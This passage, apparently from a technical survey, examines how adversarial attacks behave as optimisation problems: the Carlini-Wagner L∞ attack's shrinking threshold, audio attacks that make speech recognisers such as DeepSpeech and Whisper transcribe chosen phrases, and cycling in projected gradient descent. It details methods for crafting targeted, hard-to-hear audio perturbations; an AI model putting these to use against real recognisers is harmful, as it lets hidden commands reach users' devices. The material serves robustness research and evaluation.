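This gets worse as the number of entries grows. Take a linear classifier with equal weights on the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image, and set c to twice the smallest value that works. Each step of plain gradient descent then raises every entry by 2/3072 of the step size, while the norm term lowers the largest entry by the full step size, cancelling about 1,500 of those increases. A step size of 0.01 would be far too coarse, since the whole perturbation typically needs to be only about 0.013. With a step size of 0.001, the search would need about 40,000 steps to reach that size. A larger c would speed this up, but in a deep network it would also leave the distance term with almost no effect on the early steps.

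### What a fixed step size guarantees

The L∞ norm has no gradient where two entries tie for largest, so the example uses a subgradient instead. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of any flat surface that touches the function's graph at that point and never rises above it. At the tie, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both subgradients, and so is every weighted average of them.

Shor and others in the Soviet Union developed the method of stepping against a subgradient in the 1960s and 1970s. The lecture notes by Boyd and Mutapcic (2008), *Subgradient Methods*, give the standard result on how close it gets. Let F be the objective, F* its minimum, δ* the point where F reaches it, α the step size and g the subgradient. One step changes the squared distance to the optimum as follows:

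‖δ_new − δ*‖² ≤ ‖δ − δ*‖² − 2α(F(δ) − F*) + α²‖g‖².

The middle term brings the search closer, but it shrinks as the objective approaches its minimum. The last term moves the search farther away and does not necessarily shrink. At (0.50, 0.50) in the example, the middle term is zero and the last is 0.01, so the next step moves the search 0.1 away from that point.

Summing this inequality over many steps shows that the best objective value found so far ends up within G²α/2 of the minimum, where G is the length of the longest subgradient. With G = 1 and α = 0.1, this bound is 0.05. The objective values at the six points of the cycle exceed the minimum by 0.03 on average, so the cycle is consistent with the bound.

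A smooth function has no such floor if the step size is small enough, because its gradient shrinks near the minimum and the last term shrinks with it.

### Smaller steps, best points and line searches

Cutting the step size to 0.01 makes the cycle ten times smaller but doesn't remove it. From the same start, the search now first reaches the optimum after 50 steps instead of five. Boyd and Mutapcic show that the number of steps their bound requires grows with the square of the precision, so reducing the initial uncertainty by a factor of 1,000 takes at least a million steps.

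They also tested the method on minimising the maximum of 100 linear functions of 20 variables, a problem much like minimising the L∞ norm. Longer steps made faster progress at first but stalled farther from the minimum.

Subgradient descent converges to the minimum of a convex function with bounded subgradients if the step size decreases at a suitable rate, such as in proportion to 1/√k at step k. It was still very slow in the same test, and the guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks because their loss is not convex.

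Another standard precaution is to keep the best point found so far, since a subgradient step can raise the objective. In the cycle above, this would rescue the optimum. That depends on a lucky start, however. If the search begins at (0.50, 0.43), it runs through a different cycle:

(0.50, 0.43), (0.46, 0.49), (0.52, 0.45), (0.48, 0.51), (0.54, 0.47), (0.44, 0.47), and back.

Only (0.54, 0.47) fools the model, and its distortion is 8% above the minimum. The lowest objective, 0.516, is at (0.48, 0.51). This is well within the theoretical bound, but the entries add up to only 0.99, so the attack fails. Because the bound limits the objective, it doesn't give an attacker the limit they need on the distortion of a perturbation that works.

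Choosing each step size by an exact line search, which moves to the lowest point along the chosen direction, can be even worse. From (0.50, 0.40), the search moves to (0.46, 0.46) and gets stuck there, at a perturbation that doesn't fool the model. Ties go to δ₁, so any further move would raise δ₂ and increase the objective. Stanford University's lecture slides, *subgradient methods*, warn of this danger using the function |x₁| + 2|x₂|.

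At that tie, a better subgradient splits the norm's pull equally between the two entries. It would take 0.05 from each while the loss added 0.06, and both would rise together towards 0.50. But two entries of a real perturbation are almost never exactly equal, and if they differ by even a millionth, the whole pull falls on the larger one. A remedy therefore has to act on entries that are nearly the largest too. Proximal steps can do this by solving a small problem that contains the norm itself instead of following its slope. Carlini and Wagner changed the penalty instead.

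### Penalising everything above a threshold

They replaced the norm with a charge on every entry that exceeds a threshold τ:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

If the entries are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and τ is 0.5, the first two exceed it by 0.4 and 0.2, and the penalty is 0.6. Both feel a pull of the same strength, while the other two can change freely. (The formula printed in the paper omits the absolute value. Taken literally, it would leave an entry of −0.9 unpenalised.)

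The threshold also lets the search stop. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when the model errs and no entry exceeds τ, so any such point is a minimum. If τ is 0.54 in the two-entry example, the objective is zero throughout the triangle with corners at (0.46, 0.54), (0.54, 0.46) and (0.54, 0.54). A search that lands inside the triangle does not move, because the slope there is zero.

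In the L2 attack, c determined how far the minimum lay from the image, but here τ sets that distance. As long as some perturbation satisfies both conditions, every positive c gives the same set of minimisers. c still affects the search, because it scales the loss's gradient. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which used the attack to test defences, set the initial learning rate to 0.01/c. This kept the loss's contribution to each step constant as c changed, which proved critical for finding adversarial examples.

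The attack lowers τ in stages. With the same start, step size and c as before, and τ = 0.6, the example goes like this:

| τ | Path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | (0.50, 0.40) → (0.56, 0.46) | succeeds |
| 0.54 | (0.56, 0.46) → (0.46, 0.46) → (0.52, 0.52) | succeeds |
| 0.486 | – | no solution |

In the first stage, neither entry exceeds the threshold, so the loss pushes both up until the model errs. In the second, the penalty first pulls δ₁ down by 0.10, and then the loss raises both entries together. In the third, two entries of at most 0.486 can't add up to 1, so the search stops with a distortion of 0.52, 4% above the optimum.

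Carlini and Wagner wrote that the new penalty prevents oscillation because it acts on all large values at once. It does stop the entries from taking turns, but with a fixed step size the search can still jump over the solutions. Starting from (0.515, 0.515) with τ = 0.51, both entries move together through 0.415, 0.475, 0.535, 0.435, 0.495, 0.555 and 0.455, then return to 0.515. None of these values lies between 0.50 and 0.51, where the solutions on this path are. Smaller steps prevent this because the solutions now span an interval. That interval narrows as τ nears the true minimum, so the last successful stage is the hardest.

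Later attacks on speech recognition lowered a limit on loudness in a similar way. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) uses a falling threshold to design a faint trigger, a pattern that makes a tampered model misbehave. It also reports that the plain L∞ penalty left gradient descent oscillating between two solutions, but its wording follows Carlini and Wagner's so closely that this is weak evidence of a second, independent observation.

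### How fast the threshold falls

Carlini and Wagner start with τ = 1. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so no change can exceed this, and the first stage minimises the loss without regard to the size of the changes. After each stage in which all changes stay below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and continue from that solution. If the attack fails, they double c, which starts very low, and try again until c reaches a fixed maximum. The search ends when no solution fits under the current τ.

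Starting each stage from the previous solution saves most of the computation, because that solution usually needs only a small adjustment to fit under the next threshold. It also makes the final result depend on the first stage, because if minimising the loss initially leads to a distant part of the decision boundary, the later stages start from there.

The factor of 0.9 limits the precision. If the last successful perturbation has distortion m, and the attack then correctly finds that no successful perturbation has distortion below 0.9m, the true minimum is at least 0.9m. So m is at most about 11% above the true minimum. A factor closer to 1 would narrow this gap but require more stages.

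Lowering the threshold τ from 1 to 0.013, the average distortion that Carlini and Wagner report on CIFAR-10, takes 42 reductions by a factor of 0.9. Most of those stages would be wasted, since a perturbation with a largest change of 0.05, for example, already satisfies every threshold from 1 down to 0.05.

Two later implementations skip them: *attack_cw.py*, which according to its documentation is based on the code in Carlini's *nn robust attacks* (2016), and Villalba's *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* (2020). After a success, both lower τ to the largest change actually present and then multiply it by 0.9. If the first solution has a largest change of 0.05, the next threshold is 0.045 instead of 0.9, and 12 further reductions bring it below 0.013. In the two-entry example, the second threshold becomes 0.504 instead of 0.54, and the search happens to land exactly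 on (0.50, 0.50).

Both implementations stop once τ falls to 1/256, about one brightness level in an image file, but they search for c differently. Villalba's implementation doubles c after a failure, as the paper describes, and carries the value over to the next threshold. *attack_cw.py* runs through the thresholds with one c, then multiplies c by ten or bisects, much as the L2 attack does.

Neither version follows the paper's stopping rule exactly. Both count a stage as successful when the model makes an error, without checking that every entry is below τ, so they can keep lowering the threshold after it has become impossible to meet. Villalba's version returns the most recent solution, which may not be the smallest one it found.

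Carlini and Wagner say that because each stage starts from the last solution, the attack takes about as long as their L2 attack from a single starting point. That is still slow, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* used only 100 test images, ten from each class, because the attack took so much computation.

Some software avoids the extra computation by solving a different problem under the same name. The "Carlini & Wagner L∞ attack" in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a library of attacks and defences, takes a radius ε from the user and applies a change of variables that keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. According to the documentation, the original attack is more computationally involved and does not guarantee such a bound. The library's version is a fixed-budget attack, so its results don't measure how well the shrinking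 threshold works.

### Against the iterative gradient sign method

The main competing attack was the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and clips the total change to ε. It is an early form of projected gradient descent, which can also fall into cycles. Moving every pixel by the same amount suits the L∞ norm, because changing the other pixels as much as the most-changed one doesn't increase the distortion. Carlini and Wagner ran the iterative method with steps of 1/256 and searched for the smallest ε that worked.

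The table gives the mean L∞ distortion. The success rate is 100% except where brackets show another figure.

| Images and target class | Shrinking threshold | Iterative gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MNIST, random | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| MNIST, hardest | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, easiest | 0.0092 | 0.0078 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, hardest | 0.019 | 0.023 |
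| ImageNet, untargeted | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet, random | 0.006 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ImageNet, least likely | 0.01 | 0.03 (98%) |

On CIFAR-10 the two attacks are close. The new attack is 7% better for random targets, but its perturbations are 18% larger for the easiest targets. This contradicts Carlini and Wagner's statement that their attacks found closer adversarial examples for every norm and dataset. Elsewhere they call their L∞ results comparable in quality to earlier work, which fits the table better.

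The schedule alone doesn't readily explain the 18%. If the search had solved every stage that had a solution, the factor of 0.9 would account for at most 11%, so the search probably failed at some stages where a small enough perturbation existed. One brightness level is 0.0039, so in absolute terms the older attack's advantage on the easiest targets is only about a third of a level, and the new attack's advantage on random targets is about a quarter.

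The shrinking threshold helps on harder tasks. When the target was the least likely class on ImageNet, the new attack needed a largest change of 0.01, or between two and three brightness levels, while iterative gradient sign needed 0.03. The true gap may be wider, because the older attack's mean leaves out the 2% of images on which it failed. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet are too easy to show a difference between the methods. Even the single-step fast gradient sign method needed a largest change of only 0.004, about one brightness level.

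Better results came at a price, as the new attack took about ten times as long as iterative gradient sign.

The new attack also succeeded on every image when Carlini and Wagner tested it on defensively distilled networks. For random targets, the mean distortion rose from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. They say the L∞ attack performs "approximately equally" on distilled networks, but this is true only of MNIST. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, they report a mean of 0.002, less than a quarter of the figure for the undistilled network. This is probably a misprint, since the other CIFAR-10 figures rose.

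### The change of variables under L∞

Both reimplementations keep pixels in range with the tanh change of variables from the L2 attack. That choice made little difference to L2 distortion, but it may matter more here. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, recombined the components of well-known attacks into 576 attacks, 192 for each of three norms. They ran each one for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, repeated this ten times and compared the median results.

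The L∞ attacks split into two clearly separate groups, and those that used the change of variables broadly did worse than those that didn't. The L2 attacks performed much alike.

Sheatsley and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the shape of tanh. Their L∞ attacks take the sign of the gradient, so every variable moves by the same amount. With the change of variables, equal moves in w change the pixels unequally. A mid-grey pixel changes about 14 times as much as one at 0.982, and most pixels in MNIST are close to pure black or white. A few grey pixels then determine the L∞ distortion while the rest hardly change, even though the rest could change as much without increasing the distortion.

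The shrinking threshold might suffer less from this, because it pulls back the pixels that have moved too far and lets the others catch up. The 2022 experiments by Sheatsley and colleagues can't show whether it does, because they left out the special L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's attack so that all the attacks under one norm would work in the same way.

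## Speech recognition and a loudness limit lowered in stages

In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner moved from images to speech and again lowered a limit in stages. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text. The attacker chooses a recording and a phrase, and the attack looks for a quiet noise that makes DeepSpeech transcribe the recording as that phrase, with every letter correct. Carlini and Wagner were less interested in untargeted attacks, since a misspelt transcript does little for an attacker.

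### From sound to text

DeepSpeech takes in a recording as 16,000 samples per second, each a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. It divides the recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, for the space and for a blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks produces the text. The frames "h e l l o" become "helo", so spelling "hello" requires a blank between the two l's.

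Many frame sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter a has 0.4. Only two blanks give empty text, with probability 0.36. The other three sequences all give "a", and their probabilities add up to 0.64. The connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, which is 0.45 for "a" and 1.02 for empty text. An attacker can therefore lower the loss for a target phrase without first choosing which frame carries which letter.

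No recogniser can check every possible phrase, so DeepSpeech has to approximate the most probable one. Greedy decoding takes the most likely character in each frame, which gives empty text in the example. Beam search follows several sequences and adds the probabilities of those that produce the same text, so it can find the more probable text, "a".

The attack computes gradients through the whole system, back to the individual audio samples. The fast gradient sign method never made the system transcribe a target phrase. It lowered the loss quickly near the original recording, but the loss soon levelled off, and only an iterative search lowered it further.

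### Loudness in decibels

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion by comparing the noise's highest peak with the recording's:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀( max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ| ) decibels (dB).

This measure is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale, so for a given recording, the perturbation with the smallest peak has the lowest decibel figure. The figures are negative because the noise is quieter than the recording, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in peak amplitude. At −31 dB the noise's peak is about 2.8% of the recording's, and at −38 dB it is about 1.3%.

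Comparing the peak loudness of the noise and the speech ignores when each peak occurs. A noise at −31 dB is faint beside the loudest syllable but can be much louder than a pause between words.

### A limit beside a smooth norm

Carlini and Wagner write that minimising an L∞ distortion directly will "often oscillate around a solution without converging". Their evidence is the earlier work on images, where the norm's gradient acts on one entry at a time. For speech they therefore solve

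minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · loss(x + δ)
subject to distortion ≤ τ,

starting with a large τ. When the attack finds a noise that produces the target phrase, they lower τ and resume from that noise, until no solution fits.

The speech attack treats τ as a hard limit, which it can enforce by clipping every sample of the perturbation that exceeds it. In the image attack, τ was part of a penalty that replaced the norm and did not apply to changes smaller than τ. The speech attack keeps the smooth squared L2 norm in its objective, which also penalizes samples below the limit.

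The two-pixel linear example, with margin 1 and weights (3, 4), shows how the limit turns an L2 solution into an L∞ solution. Here the loss is the margin, cut off at zero, and c is 0.1.

| τ | Minimiser | L2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2000 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | (−0.133, −0.15) | 0.2007 | 0.15 |
| 0.145 | (−0.14, −0.145) | 0.2016 | 0.145 |
| 0.14 | no solution | – | – |

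With τ at 1 the limit has no effect, and the search finds the L2 minimum. Each lower limit then caps the change to the second pixel, so the first must change more. The true L∞ minimum is 1/7, or about 0.143, just under the last limit at which the search succeeded.

As under L2, but unlike in the image attack, c determines whether the minimum lies on the boundary. A lower limit can require a larger c. In the example, c = 0.09 is enough for the first two rows. At τ = 0.145, the first pixel has to change by 0.14, but the squared norm limits the change to 0.135, so the attack fails even though a solution exists.

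### The first results

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, and attacked each with ten randomly chosen target phrases. They used Adam for up to 5,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 10 on the 16-bit scale. The attack succeeded for all 1,000 pairs of recording and phrase, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. They compare this to the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking.

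The 95% interval runs from −15 to −45 dB, which means the noise's peak ranged from 18% to 0.6% of the recording's peak. Averaging decibels gives a geometric mean, so the ordinary average of these percentages would be higher than 2.8%. Each extra character in the target phrase required noise about 0.1 dB louder, while longer recordings seemed easier to attack.

Generating one example took about an hour on a single Nvidia 1080Ti graphics card. Generating ten at once cut this to a few minutes each, although each still needed some individual fine-tuning.

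### A margin for every frame

Minimizing the CTC loss, like minimizing cross-entropy on images, keeps changing the input after the attack has succeeded. If DeepSpeech already transcribes the audio as "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", minimizing the loss also makes the A more like an A, which uses distortion unnecessarily.

Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage that applies the margin loss from their image attacks to every frame. Each frame's loss is how far the highest-scoring other character leads the target character, or zero once the target is ahead. They describe this loss in the text, but the printed formula swaps the two scores, so it would penalise frames where the target is already ahead.

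A loss for each frame requires an alignment, which assigns a character to every frame. Trying all alignments would take far too long, so the attack uses the most likely character in each frame of the noisy recording from the first stage. It keeps that alignment fixed and continues from the same noise. It also replaces the single weight c with a separate weight for each character, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a weight large enough for the hardest would be too large for the rest.

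The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, so the peak is less than half as high. But the result is guaranteed only against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target exactly. The two-frame example shows how this can happen. If the target is empty text, the blank leads in both frames and the margin loss is zero, yet "a" is the more probable phrase.

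The 7 dB gain was therefore achieved under a weaker requirement, and it reflects the combined effect of the new loss, the separate weights and a second round of optimisation. The paper also does not isolate the effect of the staged limit. It includes no run with the squared L2 norm alone, with a fixed τ or with the plain L∞ objective, so the 100% success rate shows that the combination works but not how much lowering τ reduced the loudness of the noise.

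Distortion depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Distortion | Noise peak relative to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to a chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, margin loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Speech to text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Classical music to a chosen phrase | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech to silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can output at most fifty characters per second, one for every frame. The attack on music needed 20,000 iterations. Speech is easy to silence, which may explain why long recordings make better sources, because the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit and keep the rest.

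### Lowering the limit first, then hiding the noise

In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues kept the staged limit but used it only to find a good starting point. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser that outputs its transcript one piece at a time, so they replaced the CTC loss with cross-entropy.

The loudness limit starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. Every tenth iteration, the attack checks whether Lingvo outputs the target phrase. If it does, the new limit is 0.8 times the smaller of the old limit and the noise's peak. For example, if the noise peaks at 1,500 under a limit of 2,000, the new limit is 1,200 rather than 1,600. Each reduction lowers the limit by at least 1.9 dB. This stage uses only the loss and the clipping, with no L2 term, and ends after 1,000 iterations.

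The attack then drops the loudness limit and minimises audibility instead. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. Qin and colleagues use the original recording to compute how loud a noise can be at each frequency and moment before a listener would notice it. They penalise only the amount by which the perturbation exceeds this masking threshold. The penalty has the same form as the one in the image attack, with a separate τ for every frequency and moment.

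The penalty's weight, α, starts at 0.05. Over 4,000 iterations, the attack checks for the target phrase every 20 iterations and multiplies α by 1.2 if the phrase is found. It also checks every 50 iterations and multiplies α by 0.8 if the phrase is not found.

Qin and colleagues report that it was hard to minimise the audibility penalty from the start with no limit on the noise. Noise that fools the network is easier to push under the masking threshold if it is already small. This is a practical reason to lower the limit first, though they give no figures for the one-stage version.

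The attack succeeded on all 1,000 recordings. In a listening test, 80 people reported background noise in 19% of untouched recordings, 23% of the new examples and 66% of those made with the 2018 attack. The difference between the untouched recordings and the new examples was not significant. But when listeners heard a new example next to the original, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

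A perturbation's peak amplitude is a poor measure of how audible it is, because an L∞ limit spreads noise evenly through the recording, including the quiet parts where nothing masks it.

In simulated rooms with echoes, neither this attack nor the 2018 one ever succeeded. Qin and colleagues succeeded 63% of the time by lowering the limit as before and then raising it by 300 units, so that the noise could work in many rooms at once. Listeners heard noise in all of these examples.

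### The staged limit on newer recognisers

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, released an implementation that later researchers have built on. It uses the 2018 objective and lowers the L∞ limit as the attack succeeds. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares L2 lengths instead of peaks and is higher when the noise is quieter, so its values can't be compared directly with peak-based ones. For example, if a recording's peak is five times its root-mean-square level and the noise stays at its limit throughout, −31 dB by peaks is a signal-to-noise ratio of 17 dB.

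The attack succeeded on all 100 recordings against each of five recognisers built on Transformers, with ratios of 32 to 40 dB. It needed louder noise against two older designs built on LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, and succeeded on only 66% of recordings for one and 91% for the other. Adding the audibility stage of Qin and colleagues changed the ratios by at most 3 dB.

Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, was harder to attack. The first word fragment of the transcript was especially hard to change, so Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, doubled its weight in the loss. They started the limit at 0.1, where the largest possible sample is 1, and multiplied it by 0.7 after each success, at most eight times in 2,000 steps. The limit therefore could not fall below about 0.006, so the attack may overstate the smallest distortion for easy recordings.

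The attack succeeded on 76% to 100% of recordings for the English-only versions of Whisper and on 53% to 82% for the multilingual ones. With only 17 recordings per model, a single recording changes these rates by about six points. The noise levels are hard to interpret because Olivier and Raj say they count only attacks with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB, but report an average of 26.6 dB for the successes on the largest model.

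*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) still used the 2018 objective and followed Olivier and Raj's implementation, so its attack presumably lowers the loudness limit too. With 4,000 iterations per recording, the attack failed on at most 1% of examples for eleven of the twelve English models and on 8% for the twelfth, a version of Whisper.

These examples were fragile, however. One recogniser transcribed every example as the target phrase in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 17% of them in a 16-bit format called BF16. Tiny numerical differences can undo adversarial noise that only just works, as rounding did with images. Carlini and Wagner had already found that slight random noise spoiled their examples, and that the adversarial noise had to be about 10 dB louder to withstand it. When Pizarro and colleagues optimised the adversarial noise for three number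 formats at once, it succeeded every time on the three German models they tested and was only 1 to 2.4 dB louder.

### What has replaced it

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) raises the weight of the audibility penalty in stages instead of lowering a loudness limit. The weight starts at zero and rises by a fixed amount each time the recogniser outputs the target phrase in all of more than 700 simulated rooms. Protopopov planned to reach a weight of 1 but gave up well before that because the number of iterations grew exponentially. Generating an example took one hour at weight 0 and 11.5 hours at 0.15. This slowdown fits the difficulty that Qin and colleagues described, although the many rooms also made the task harder.

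The example made at weight 0 worked in none of ten attempts when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, while the one made at 0.15 worked in four. Protopopov attributes the improvement to the audibility penalty, but the longer search could explain it equally well, because the second example had far more iterations to adapt to the rooms.

A masking threshold can also serve as a hard limit. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, a 2025 paper on attacks against noise-removal software, lowers the whole threshold by 12 dB and clips the perturbation to it at every frequency and moment. In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) play about a second of sound before the speech begins, instead of searching for a small change. They shape the sound to resemble a car horn or a notification tone. Unlike noise fitted to one recording, the same sound works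 whatever the speaker says next.

Many current evaluations keep the L∞ limit fixed. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) set it from each recording's average power, so that the signal-to-noise ratio is at least 27 dB, and try to cause as many transcription errors as possible. Such untargeted attacks have no exact phrase to match, and the share of wrong words rises with the noise, so there is no obvious point at which to lower the limit. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) ran a separate attack at each of five limits. Whisper's word error rate rose from 5% on clean speech to 38% at a limit of 0.001 and 96% at 0.02. Random noise of the same size as the 0.02 attack gave only 6%.

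## Cycles in projected gradient descent with a fixed limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual attack when the L∞ limit, ε, is fixed. It raises the model's loss, usually cross-entropy, as far as it can while keeping the perturbation within ε. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

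Like the iterative gradient sign method, each iteration moves every pixel by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign and clips the total change. With L for the loss, the rule is:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, ε).

Clipping each entry separately is the projection onto the L∞ ball, and a second clip keeps the pixels between 0 and 1.

Taking the gradient's sign suits the L∞ norm and also lets a tiny gradient move the image as far as a large one. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks in their benchmark rescale the gradient in this or a similar way. The drawback is that the sign step doesn't get shorter as the search nears the best point.

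### A search that bounces along the edge

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss is highest at δ = (1.4, 0.6), falling with the square of the distance from there. The model errs only within 0.3 of that point. With ε = 1 (in arbitrary units), the ball contains no adversarial example, since the nearest one changes the first pixel by 1.1. PGD starts at zero with α = 0.25:

| Step | δ | Signs of the gradient |
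|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | +, + |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | +, + |
| 2 | (0.50, 0.50) | +, + |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | +, − |
| 4 | (1, 0.50) | +, + |
| 5 | (1, 0.75) | +, − |
| 6 | (1, 0.50) | +, + |

From step 4 on, each step moves the first pixel past the limit and clipping moves it back. The second pixel would have to stop at 0.6, but the steps only move it between 0.50 and 0.75, so the search alternates forever between two points on the edge of the ball.

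A cycle can also make PGD miss an adversarial example that exists. Suppose the model misclassified every point within 0.405 of (1.4, 0.6). Then (1, 0.6), which is 0.4 away, would be an adversarial example. PGD would still fail, because the two points of the cycle are 0.412 and 0.427 away. Halving the step at (1, 0.50) would move the search to (1, 0.625), which is within the 0.405 radius, so the search would succeed.

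This cycle has a different cause from the oscillation under a penalised L∞ norm, where the norm's subgradient made the entries alternate. In PGD the norm is only a limit and contributes no gradient. Ordinary gradient steps would converge in this example, because the gradient on the second pixel shrinks as the pixel nears 0.6. With α = 0.25, each step would halve the remaining gap.

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, explain this using optimisation theory. Taking the sign of the gradient is the same as dividing each entry by its absolute value, so PGD is an ordinary projected gradient method whose step size depends only on the latest gradient. Such a method can fail to converge even on convex problems. They instead divide by an average over past gradients. When the current gradient shrinks, this average stays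 larger for a while, so the step shrinks too. They prove convergence for convex problems, so the guarantee does not cover deep networks. Their experiments mainly test whether adversarial examples transfer to other models.

### Stopping at the first repeat

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the cycles to save computation. In plain PGD, the current perturbation alone determines the next one, so a search that returns to an earlier point must repeat the same path. None of the points on that path fooled the model the first time, so the attack cannot succeed and can be stopped.

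The argument holds only for a fixed step and a deterministic model. With momentum, the next step also depends on the previous position, so returning to one earlier point does not prove that PGD will repeat the same path. Even when the argument holds, it shows only that this run of PGD has failed. The image may still have an adversarial example within the limit, as in the two-pixel example.

Storing and comparing every perturbation would take a lot of memory. Doldo and colleagues instead multiply each perturbation by a fixed random vector to get a single number, then store a short hash of that number for quick comparison. Two different perturbations could share a hash and stop the attack too early, but the accuracy figures with and without cycle detection were identical on all 12 models.

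They ran up to 1,000 iterations per image with α = ε/4, using a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last column counts only images that the attack failed to change.

| Images | Model | Accuracy under attack | Iterations saved | Median iterations before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 90.8% | 82 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 59.27% | 91.0% | 79 |
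| ImageNet | XCiT-S12 | 42.70% | 89.9% | 88 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 41.7% | 578 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 91.8% | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_edm | 44.93% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 95.6% | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 96.2% | 34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_trades | 40.22% | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon2019 | 62.01% | 45.8% | 442 |
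| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 95.4% | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | R18_ddpm | 59.61% | 96.4% | 33 |

The baseline already stopped as soon as it fooled the model, so these savings come only from detecting cycles. Several popular libraries don't check for success and run every iteration, although the median successful attack on these models took only two or three.

In most cases, running time fell almost as much as the iteration count. For Carmon2019, it fell by 35%, while iterations fell by 46%. For the two CIFAR-100 models on which the attack rarely cycled, the extra checks made it up to 2% slower. Doldo and colleagues don't explain why those two models differ from the rest. With a budget of 100 iterations, the savings were still 20% to 60% for several models.

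Most cycles had two points. Cycles of four or more were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, whose images have far more pixels. On one CIFAR-10 image, a two-point cycle began only after 845 iterations, and another run entered a four-point cycle after 934. Doldo and colleagues saw no cycles in the interior of the ball.

When the search starts from zero with α = ε/4, each entry can take nine values between −ε and ε, so the search must eventually repeat a point. But a CIFAR-10 image allows around 9^3072 combinations, so it is not obvious why cycles form so soon. The likely reason is that most entries reach the limit and stay there. In one two-point cycle on Carmon2019, the cosine similarity between successive sign patterns settled near 0.7. For lists of +1s and −1s, this value equals one minus twice the share of entries that differ. About 15% of the entries, or some 460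 of 3,072, were therefore reversing direction at every step while the others kept the same direction.

You can't detect a cycle from a loss curve, because the curve looks flat whether the search has converged or is alternating between two similar values. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a few iterations. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of several images, and the final losses were close together though the end points were far apart. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would find much better points.

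*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) likewise reported that the mean loss levelled off within 20 steps on a small network trained on pictures of clothing. Durgule also tracked the cosine similarity between successive gradients and read negative values as a sign of oscillation. This test can miss a cycle. In the two-pixel example, the gradients at the two points are proportional to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.3), so their cosine similarity is positive, at 0.82. Checking for repeated points is more reliable, but Durgule didn't do this.

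### Auto-PGD and its shrinking step

An attack can also respond to a cycle by shortening its step and continuing. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced Auto-PGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other, and shortens the step as the attack goes on, so the user has to choose only the number of iterations.

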